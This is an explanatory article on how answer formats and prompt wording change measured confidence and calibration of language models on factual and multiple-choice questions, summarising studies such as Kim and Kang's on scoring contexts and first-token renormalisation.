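# Answer Format and Measured Confidence in Language Models on Factual Questions

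## What is held fixed, what is constrained and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a text with likely next words. Companies and researchers test what these models have learned about the world by asking them factual questions and checking the replies against reference answers. Many also want to measure the model's confidence, a number for how likely a given reply is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on its mistakes, that model is much more useful, because its user can see which answers to check. To collect thousands of answers and confidence measurements, testers usually require replies in a set format, which can change both the answers and the measured confidence.

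Take the question "Which metal has the chemical symbol W?" A tester might put it to a model in any of these ways.

| Way of asking | What the prompt adds to the question | A right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Freeform | Nothing | The metal with the symbol W is tungsten, once known as wolfram. |
| One word | "Answer in one word." | Tungsten |
| Lettered options | A. Titanium, B. Tungsten, C. Tin, D. Zinc. "Answer with a letter." | B |
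| JSON (a notation in which programs exchange named fields) | "Answer in JSON with a field called answer." | {"answer": "tungsten"} |

The fact, the wording of the question and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are the same in all four rows. The rows differ in the text that comes before the answer and in the set of replies a grader should accept. In the freeform row, the model can write any amount of text before it reaches the word "tungsten", while in the one-word row it has to start with that word. In the options row, the word is already in the prompt, and the model has to produce a letter.

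### What a token probability is conditional on

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loop. The model takes the sequence so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, that token joins the end of the sequence, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply *y* after a text *x* is therefore a product:

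$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the reply, and each factor is the probability of one token given *x* and the part of the reply already written. The text *x* is everything that comes before the reply: the question, any instruction, any list of options, and the markers that chat software uses to separate the user's turn from the model's. Because every factor depends on *x*, "tungsten" has no single probability under a model, only a probability given a particular preceding text.

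Suppose that when the prompt contains only the question, the most likely first token is "The", because people tend to reply in sentences, and "Tungsten" has a probability of 0.1. Adding "Answer in one word" might raise that probability to 0.9. (These figures are invented.) The instruction would do this by indicating the form of the answer, without improving the model's knowledge of chemistry.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe a language model as giving a distribution over strings rather than facts. The same query can be posed as an unfinished sentence, as a question with a space for the answer, or as a question that follows a few solved examples, and they treat the results as three different distributions. Several strings can also express the same answer, so "Tungsten", "wolfram" and "It's tungsten" split the probability even though all three are correct. One can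 add up the probabilities of strings that share a meaning, but then somebody has to decide which group a reply like "probably tungsten" belongs in.

Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written text should say "heads" as often as writers do, which need not be 60%. A model meant to predict the next toss as accurately as possible should say "heads" every time, with probability 1. Only a model that estimates the probability of the event should give 0.6. Each of the three could be doing its job perfectly. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the sound way to get the probability of an event is to have the model write it down.

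That conclusion is open to dispute, because a written "60%" is also a string and also depends on the prompt. The narrower point, that a token probability is not by definition the probability that a claim is true, seems hard to deny. It might still be a good estimate of that probability, but showing this takes evidence.

### Kinds of constraint, and two ways to impose them

A format constraint is any requirement on the shape of an answer that leaves the question unchanged. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, start from the natural expectation that such a requirement concerns only presentation and should not change performance. This expectation is more reasonable for some constraints than for others. They measure departures from it as accuracy on freeform answers minus accuracy under the constraint. This difference can be called the format penalty, and it is positive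 when the format lowers accuracy.

A *wrapper* is the text that must surround the answer, such as the braces and field names of JSON. In principle, it can hold any answer of any length. A *length limit*, by contrast, removes space the model could use to work towards an answer or express doubt. *MulDimIF* (2025), a framework for testing how well models follow instructions, accordingly puts format and length in separate categories.

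An *option list* is a borderline case under the definition. It leaves the wording of the question unchanged, but the task becomes recognising a name instead of recalling one, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

A *confidence field* is a part of the response where the model states how confident it is in its answer. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, prompts models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

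Real prompts often combine several requirements. The one in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asks for a best guess and a confidence score together, in JSON. Such a prompt differs from the bare question in more than one way, so a difference in scores between the two cannot be attributed to any single change.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) classifies constraints differently, using "format constraint" only for rules about structure. It calls rules that exclude answers of the wrong data type or length "validity constraints", and rules that restrict the steps before the answer "reasoning constraints". Under that scheme, an option list would count as a validity constraint. Because "format constraint" can have a narrower meaning in one paper than in another, it helps to check how each paper uses the term before comparing their results.

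A format constraint can be requested or enforced. A *format request* is a sentence in the prompt. It changes the text on which every probability depends, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the format. *Format enforcement*, also known as constrained decoding, acts during generation. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Enforcement can guarantee a letter even when the model would otherwise have been much more likely to write a sentence.

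Experimenters can request a format and enforce it separately, but this is harder in commercial products. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its enforcement feature, says that the service adds a system prompt describing the expected format whenever a developer uses the feature, so the format is always requested as well as enforced. The grammar covers only the final output, so a model required to answer in JSON need not use JSON in any "thinking" it does first.

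The strength of the guarantee varies too. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide distinguishes an older JSON mode, which ensures that the output is valid JSON, from Structured Outputs, which also ensures that the fields match the developer's specification. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the output may not conform if the model refuses a request or reaches its token limit. Anthropic's feature also does not support minimum and maximum values, so a developer can require a number in a confidence field but has to list every permitted value to keep that number between 0 and 100.

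### Three readings of confidence

**Token confidence** comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. The plain product above shrinks with every extra token, which penalises long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer *a* of *T* tokens after a text *x*, with $a_{<t}$ standing for the tokens of the answer before the *t*-th:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) \right)^{1/T}$$

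Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "tungsten" into "tung" and "sten", with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98. The product is 0.49, so the model would write this word about 49% of the time, but the word's token confidence is the geometric mean, 0.70. Using the mean removes the penalty for length, and it also raises the confidence because "sten" was nearly certain once "tung" was there. For the single-token reply "B", the product and the mean are equal.

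Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call the text that precedes an answer when its token confidence is measured the *scoring context*. It can differ from the prompt that produced the answer, because a researcher can take an answer from one prompt, place it after another, and measure the probability of its tokens there. A token confidence figure means little unless the scoring context is also known.

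**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers. Kim and Kang use a prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, also try a scale of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". They convert the phrases to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so a model using this scale cannot report confidence below 20%.

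Cook and Song also vary whether the confidence field comes before or after the answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so the confidence number can depend on the written answer only when the answer comes first.

**Sampling agreement** is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning. The tester runs the same prompt many times, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counts the matching answers. Cook and Song draw ten answers, take the most common as the model's answer, and use its share as the confidence. They drop unreadable answers, so if two of the ten are unreadable, they divide by eight.

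The method needs no access to token probabilities, which many companies do not publish, but it needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, groups answers by matching strings, which would count "tungsten" and "wolfram" as different answers. The result also depends on how randomly the model's answers are sampled, which testers control with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer nearly every time, whatever its token probabilities.

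Some methods fall between these. In P(True), one of four methods in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), the model is given its own answer and judges whether it is correct. The confidence is the probability of the token "True" relative to "False", so it is a token probability for the verdict rather than for the answer itself.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against assuming that these numbers all estimate one underlying quantity, because a model's token confidence can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Not One Belief* (2026) concludes that researchers must specify which measure they calibrate.

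### Calibration is not discrimination

A confidence measure is *calibrated* if, among the answers that get confidence 0.7, about 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

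$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. The result depends somewhat on the bins, which vary between papers. Kim and Kang use ten of equal width by default, and the SimpleQA paper plots its stated confidences in fifteen. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a root-mean-square version, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging them. Its figures are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary ECE.

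AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROC as a measure of discrimination because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so any recalibration that preserves the ranking leaves it unchanged.

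The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Under one format it gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and under another it gives the same ten answers 0.5. All the answers fall into one bin each time, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 under the first format and |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.1 under the second. The AUROC is 0.5 under both, because all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. The table adds two cases.

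| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 to all | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 to all | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 to the six right, 0.7 to the four wrong | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

A paper that reported only ECE would be correct that moving from 0.9 to 0.5 cut calibration error by two thirds, but this would not help a user find the four wrong answers. The row with an ECE of zero is no more helpful. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time. The last row has the worst ECE of the four, yet discarding its answers below 0.8 leaves six answers, all of them right. The Brier score ranks that row first, but a change in the Brier score alone does not show whether calibration or discrimination caused it.

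### Three questions about a changed score

When a score changes with the answer format, it helps to check separately whether the model's answer, its confidence or its knowledge changed.

A model may answer six out of ten questions correctly under each of two formats, but not the same six. Total scores would not show this difference, so the answers have to be compared question by question.

A change in confidence is easiest to interpret when the answer is held fixed, as when a researcher scores the string "tungsten" after two different prompts. If the model answers "tungsten" under one format and "titanium" under the other, the two confidences are for different claims, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of format on confidence.

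Knowledge is the hardest of the three to test. The weights are identical in all four versions of the tungsten question, so changing the format neither adds to nor removes what the model learned about chemistry in training. The format can still affect the answer. An option list may remind the model of the name, and a one-word limit may cut off the reasoning that would have led to it. If the model gives a fact under one format but not another, whether it knows that fact depends on what one means by knowing, which neither accuracy nor ECE can settle.

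## How the instruction changes the probability of an identical answer

Kim and Kang isolated the effect of format on confidence by holding the answer fixed. They had each model answer a question once and kept the answer, the model's stated confidence and the label of right or wrong. They then measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding texts, so any change in token confidence must come from the preceding text.

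The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from four datasets: 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ, 817 questions about common falsehoods from TruthfulQA, and 1,155 exam questions from MMLU. SciQ and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, but the main experiment left out the answer options. The five models and four datasets make 20 settings, with 19,604 scored answers in total.

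The answers came from a prompt with instructions to give a short guess and the probability that it is correct, on lines that begin "Guess:" and "Probability:". Kim and Kang then measured the token confidence of each guess in three contexts.

| Scoring context | What the user's message contains | What comes just before the answer in the model's reply | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
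| Bare context | The question, then "Answer:" | Nothing | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Answer slot | The question | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Guess slot | The full prompt that produced the answer | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Mean token confidence in the same answers is almost five times as high in the Guess slot as in the bare context. Excluding TruthfulQA, the models were correct about 49% of the time. Token confidence in the bare context was below accuracy in 14 of the remaining 15 settings, but in the Guess slot it was above accuracy on average. A researcher would therefore call these models underconfident after using only the bare context, or overconfident after using only the Guess slot.

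AUROC was higher in the Guess slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings. The slot therefore changed the order of the scores, because raising every score while keeping the order would have left AUROC the same. Token confidence was only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones in the bare context, but fairly good at it in the Guess slot.

The scoring context can change whether token confidence or stated confidence is the better measure. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 regardless of scoring context, because Kim and Kang held it fixed. On average, stated confidence was better in the bare context, and token confidence was better in the Guess slot. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 settings under AUROC and in 8 under ECE, counting only changes that the 95% intervals support.

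The effect was about as large as the difference that such comparisons are meant to measure. In the bare context, the two measures differed by 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC, and moving to the Guess slot shifted those differences by 0.287 and 0.189. The intervals for the shift excluded zero in 19 settings under ECE and 17 under AUROC. By point estimate, there were 8 ECE flips at every bin count Kim and Kang tried between 5 and 50. Asking for confidence from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 produced a shift of about the same size.

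### Which part of the prompt matters

The bare context and the Guess slot differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang built up the longer prompt in stages. They paired each of four user messages with either "Answer:" or "Guess:" as the label at the start of the model's reply, and scored the same answers in all eight combinations.

| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean token confidence after "Answer:" | Mean token confidence after "Guess:" |
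|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Question with answer-only instruction | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The answer-only instruction tells the model to give only its guess, as briefly as possible and not in a complete sentence. When "Answer:" precedes the answer, adding this instruction raises mean token confidence from 0.185 to 0.562, more than two thirds of the way to the Guess slot's 0.732. It also changes the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.175, while moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply changes that difference by only 0.031.

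The effect of the label depends on the rest of the prompt. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raises AUROC from 0.549 to 0.611 with the question alone, but barely changes it with the answer-only instruction. Perhaps "Guess:" makes a short reply more likely, which is redundant when the instruction already requires one. With the full prompt, the same replacement raises AUROC from 0.709 to 0.757, possibly because that prompt instructs the model to write its answer after "Guess:".

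After "Guess:", asking for a probability raises mean token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. The model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

The percentage of the shift attributed to each edit depends on the order of the edits. AUROC rises by 0.208 from the Answer slot to the Guess slot. The answer-only instruction accounts for 0.173 of this (83%) if "Answer:" is still in place, and 0.109 (52%) if "Guess:" has already replaced it. Kim and Kang therefore report each figure as the change along a particular path. The instruction raised AUROC for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.060 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.225 for Qwen2.5-7B.

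Rewording a prompt changes confidence much less if the prompt still requires a brief answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", all of which required a concise answer. It compared confidence across prompts only where the answers had the same meaning. Its robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across the prompts, averaged over questions. For confidence based on the answer's token probabilities, the score was 0.94 on SciQ and 0.95 on PopQA, another set of factual questions, so the typical standard deviation was 0.05 or 0.06. For comparison, the numbers 0.149 and 0.732 have a standard deviation of 0.29. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that token confidence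 is sensitive mainly to the kind of reply a prompt requires.

### Competition between wordings

This is probably because a model divides its probability among all the ways of writing a reply. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. The longer name means the same thing, but people rarely write it. Generic replies such as "I don't know" also take a share of the probability.

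Holtzman and colleagues were concerned with choosing between options, but whole sentences compete with short answers in the same way. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". As with the tungsten question, a preference for full sentences lowers the probability of the bare name. The probability of a meaning *m* after a text *x* is the sum over all the strings *z* that express it:

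$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{z \text{ expresses } m} p(z \mid x)$$

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) defines the amount of competition between wordings as the probability of an option's meaning, however it is worded, minus the probability of the wording that the researcher scores, summed over the options. Nobody can list every wording, so the paper uses an upper limit, which is the probability left over after counting the scored wordings. Similarly, if "Paris" has a probability of 0.15, we can't tell from that number alone whether other ways of saying Paris hold as much as the remaining 0.85 or almost none of it because the model favours Lyon.

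An example with invented numbers shows how competition can change the ranking as well as the level. A model correctly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Assume that each name is one token and that the model's preference among cities does not depend on how its sentence begins.

| | "Paris" (right) | "Sydney" (wrong) |
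|---|---|---|
| Probability of this city, whatever the wording | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Question alone: probability that the reply starts with a city's name | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Question alone: token confidence | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Answer-only instruction: probability that the reply starts with a city's name | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Answer-only instruction: token confidence | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Each token confidence is the probability that the reply starts with a city's name, multiplied by the probability that, if it does, the name is the one in the answer. Without the instruction, the wrong answer ranks higher only because this model is more likely to start with a city's name when the question is about Australia. The instruction makes a city's name equally likely to come first for both questions, so the ranking then depends on how likely the model is to choose each city.

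This explanation fits Kim and Kang's results. An instruction that forbids complete sentences should raise token confidence. It should also raise AUROC if the model's tendency to answer in sentences varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. The ablation supports this explanation only indirectly, because it does not measure the probability of the competing wordings.

Multiple-choice tests provide some more direct evidence. A common scoring method picks the option letter with the highest probability of being the model's first token. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, point out that models often start with an opening such as "I believe the answer is A" instead of a letter. They began the model's reply with a fixed opening ending in "my answer is:" and read the probabilities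 after it. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose for all eight models, by 1.8 percentage points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B, and calibration also improved.

The word "Answer:" may have had so little effect in the same position in Kim and Kang's experiment because a model can still write "The capital of France is Paris" after it, whereas "my answer is:" leaves a sentence that the answer has to complete. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

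Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling agreement, which combines different wordings of the same answer so that they no longer compete. For base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, this confidence was well calibrated for both one-word replies and full sentences. For instruction-tuned models, it was not reliably calibrated in either style, and competition between wordings cannot explain that failure.

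*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) proposes a correction that needs less compute and raises confidence where several next tokens look viable. In Xia and colleagues' robustness test, it scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, higher than ordinary token probability. However, it gave nearly the same confidence to answers with different meanings, which makes it much less useful as a measure of confidence.

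### Scoring an answer that the model wrote elsewhere

The main comparison may be biased toward the Guess slot, because the models wrote their answers there, in reply to the full prompt, and not in the bare context. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so an answer will have fairly high probability where the model chose it. The low scores in the bare context might mean only that the model would have given a different answer there.

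Kim and Kang tested this with another answer to each question, which the same model wrote after the answer-only instruction. The two answers differed for about 60% of questions. Kim and Kang scored each answer in both contexts.

| Prompt that produced the answer | Bare context | Guess slot |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Answer-only instruction | 0.157 | 0.545 |

The objection is partly right. In the Guess slot, the answer the model wrote there scores 0.187 higher than the one it wrote under the answer-only instruction, and 0.318 higher on questions where the two differ. But the answer from the answer-only instruction also rises, by 0.388, even though the model did not write it in the Guess slot. This is about two thirds of the 0.583 rise for the original answer, so where the model wrote the answer cannot account for most of the shift.

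Kim and Kang also repeated the whole comparison with the answers from the answer-only instruction. The average shift fell from 0.287 to 0.181 under ECE and from 0.189 to 0.161 under AUROC, but was still distinguishable from zero in most settings. AUROC for these answers was 0.573 in the bare context, 0.730 in the Guess slot and 0.775 after the instruction that had produced them. Token confidence seems to rank answers best in the prompt that produced them, but a different prompt that demands a short answer still works far better than the bare question.

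The model wrote all the answers in these tests in reply to two prompts that require brevity, and none in reply to the bare question. An instruction-tuned model would often reply to the bare question with a sentence, leaving no identical string to compare.

### Other formats and models

When Kim and Kang showed the options for SciQ and MMLU and asked for a letter, the ECE comparison shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. Under AUROC, the average shift was 0.043, and which measure was better never changed.

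This is not evidence that multiple-choice answers are unaffected by instructions, because even the bare context in this version of the experiment includes an instruction to give only one letter. The comparison therefore resembles the step from the answer-only instruction to the full prompt, which also had a modest effect with free answers. A single letter also leaves less room for different wordings.

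The effect did not appear to shrink in larger models. The ECE shift was between 0.337 and 0.359 in Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and 0.306 in Ministral-3-14B, compared with an average of 0.287 in the main experiment. The intervals excluded zero in every setting under both metrics.

In base models, the shift measured by ECE was 0.140, about half as large, and AUROC was higher in the Guess slot in only 9 of 20 settings. A smaller shift would make sense if chat training teaches models to open with a sentence. But base models often ignored the required format, so Kim and Kang could keep only 12% of the questions for Ministral-3-8B and 16% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 97% for Qwen3.5-9B. The remaining questions may not be typical.

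The study covers short English answers, uses one main prompt for stated confidence, and grades by string matching. It includes no closed models and no reasoning before the answer. Qwen3.5-9B can reason first, but Kim and Kang turned this off. If the answer already appears in a model's reasoning, the effect of the instruction on the final answer could be quite different.

### Moving a confidence threshold to another prompt

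Many applications use confidence to decide whether to show an answer, withhold it or pass the question to a person. Suppose a developer measures token confidence in the Guess slot and decides to withhold answers below 0.6. The same rule would withhold nearly every answer in the bare context, where the mean confidence is 0.149. A threshold of 0.15 chosen in the bare context would let nearly every answer through in the Guess slot.

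Recalibration does not solve this unless the developer repeats it for each context. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression to fit a rising curve that converts token confidence into an estimated probability of being right. When they used the curve in the context where they had fitted it, the Brier score was 0.196 for the bare context and 0.170 for the Guess slot. Using the curve from the other context raised these scores by 0.124 and 0.149, to about 0.32 in both cases. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so the transferred curve was worse than having no information about the individual answers. Transferring the curve raised the Brier score in all 20 settings.

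In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a threshold using Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They set the threshold under a default prompt so that at most 10% of the answers it let through would be wrong, then changed the prompt while keeping the same threshold.

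| Prompt | Threshold set under | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default prompt | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal academic wording | Default prompt | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Default prompt | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning prompt | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The formal wording made little difference, much like Xia and colleagues' paraphrases. The reasoning prompt raised the error rate to twice the permitted limit. Setting a new threshold brought errors back within the limit, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning prompt lowering token confidence even for right answers. That would explain why the model answered fewer questions, but lower confidence alone makes an old threshold stricter, so it should not have let more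 errors through. Accuracy or the ranking of answers must have worsened as well. A developer who had corrected only for the average drop in confidence would have loosened the threshold and probably raised the error rate further. This is one small model on one benchmark, but it shows that a threshold can let through too many errors even while the model answers fewer questions.

A threshold can also fail when the prompt stays the same but the answers come from somewhere else, for example when a model checks another model's work. In the two-answer comparison above, an answer from elsewhere gets lower token confidence in the Guess slot. Using stated confidence instead does not easily solve the problem. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models stated only 0.056 more confidence, on average, in the reference answer than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. On TriviaQA, replacing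 one correct name with another changed stated confidence by 0.114.

### What to report with a confidence score

Kim and Kang conclude that there is no neutral baseline context. When a model's confidence determines whether it answers, they recommend measuring token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer. They also provide a checklist for published results, which benchmark designers can use too. The table pairs each item with a result from their experiments.

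| Choice | What to report | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that produced the answer | The prompt and the decoding settings | In the Guess slot, an answer written there scored 0.187 higher than one written after another prompt |
| Scored answer | That the confidence and the correctness label both belong to the model's answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered mean token confidence in the Guess slot from 0.732 to 0.273 |
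| Scoring context | The full prompt, the chat template and where the answer starts | The context moved the ECE comparison by 0.287 |
| Combining token probabilities | The formula | The formula moved the ECE comparison by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Correctness rule | The rule and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in the bare context and 0.005 in the Guess slot |
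| Metrics | A ranking metric such as AUROC as well as ECE | ECE depends on accuracy, and AUROC does not |
| ECE method | The estimator and its bins | The estimator moved the comparison by 0.027 or less on average |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the difference between the two measures | Requiring support from the intervals cut the AUROC flips from 13 to 8 |
| Supplied answers | Where the answer came from and its exact wording | Rewording a correct answer changed stated confidence |

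Published comparisons often omit the context in which answers were scored or the formula for combining token probabilities. Kim and Kang examined 12 studies, covering 15 methods, that compare stated confidence with a measure based on probabilities or repeated samples. The studies stated the scoring context for 11 of the methods and the formula for 7, although some methods did not need a formula. By Kim and Kang's reading, nine methods took their score from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six from a prompt that did. Kim and Kang chose the studies selectively and only one person rated them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. But they show that papers can disagree about which measure is better partly because they scored the answers in different contexts.

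## Scoring answers against a fixed list of options

Many evaluations never let the model write an answer. Instead, the evaluator lists the permitted answers and compares their probabilities at a single position, usually the first token of the reply. For the tungsten question, with the options A. Titanium, B. Tungsten, C. Tin and D. Zinc, the steps are these:

1. The evaluator writes a prompt with the question and the lettered options, often ending in "Answer:".
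2. The model processes the prompt once and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The evaluator looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and ignores the rest.
4. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.
5. The evaluator divides that probability by the sum of the four and reports the result as the model's confidence.

The division in step 5 is called renormalisation. The same procedure works for "True" and "False", with two tokens instead of four. It takes little compute because the model generates no text, and it produces a readable answer for every question.

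### What renormalisation discards

Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.003, "B" has 0.001, and "C" and "D" have almost none. The other 0.996 is on tokens that are not option letters. Since 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.001) = 0.75, the evaluator reports that the model chose titanium with 75% confidence. It would report the same confidence if "A" had a probability of 0.75 and "B" had 0.25.

The sum, 0.004, is the *option mass*: the total probability that the next token begins one of the permitted answers. For single-token options *o* in a permitted set *O*, after a text *x*:

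$$M = \sum_{o \in O} p(o \mid x), \qquad R(a) = \frac{p(a \mid x)}{M}, \qquad p(a \mid x) = M \times R(a)$$

The renormalised confidence *R* is the probability of a letter given that the next token is one of the permitted letters, which happens four times in a thousand in the example. If the model would usually start with "The", it might go on to write "The answer is B", and the evaluator would have recorded the wrong metal as its answer. *R* would still be 75% if the model's sentences instead favoured A by three to one, and that figure would then be about right.

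Researchers still use this method with commercial models, which often reveal only the 20 most probable tokens. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to E from such a list for Gemini 2.0 Flash and rescales them to sum to 1. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates survey answers, also has a rule for letters missing from the list. It divides the unlisted probability equally among them, but caps each one's share at the probability of the least probable listed letter. If the list contains no usable letter, it assigns every option the same probability, so an even split in the results can reflect missing data.

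Renormalising can determine whether a model looks calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE with and without renormalisation for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and found an average difference of 0.149. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, ECE was 0.891 without renormalisation and 0.066 with it. Part of the average difference arose because the program that graded answers and the program that measured confidence could pick different letters from the same output. When both used the same rule to pick the letter, the average difference was 0.114. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend stating which version a paper uses, and they prefer the renormalised one for comparing studies.

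A good argument for that preference is that an unadjusted probability mixes the model's confidence in an option with its tendency to reply with a bare letter, and only the confidence is of interest. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, also renormalise, but first they compare four prompts and select the one with the highest average option mass, which they treat as a sign that the model understands the task. This order seems sensible because renormalising then discards little probability.

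### First tokens and written answers

One way to test the method is to let the model write its reply and see whether it picks the same option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with six models, giving them exam questions from MMLU and telling them to answer with only a single letter.

| Model | Questions where the two methods chose differently | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token choices |
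|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mixtral's accuracy was almost the same whether scored by its first token or by its written answer, yet the two methods disagreed on one question in eleven. On survey questions about public issues, disagreement for Llama-2-7B reached 66%, partly because the model often refused to answer. Telling the models to start with a letter did not eliminate the disagreement, and showing them an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased it for most of them. With that example, the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama-2-70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except where the two methods already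 agreed.

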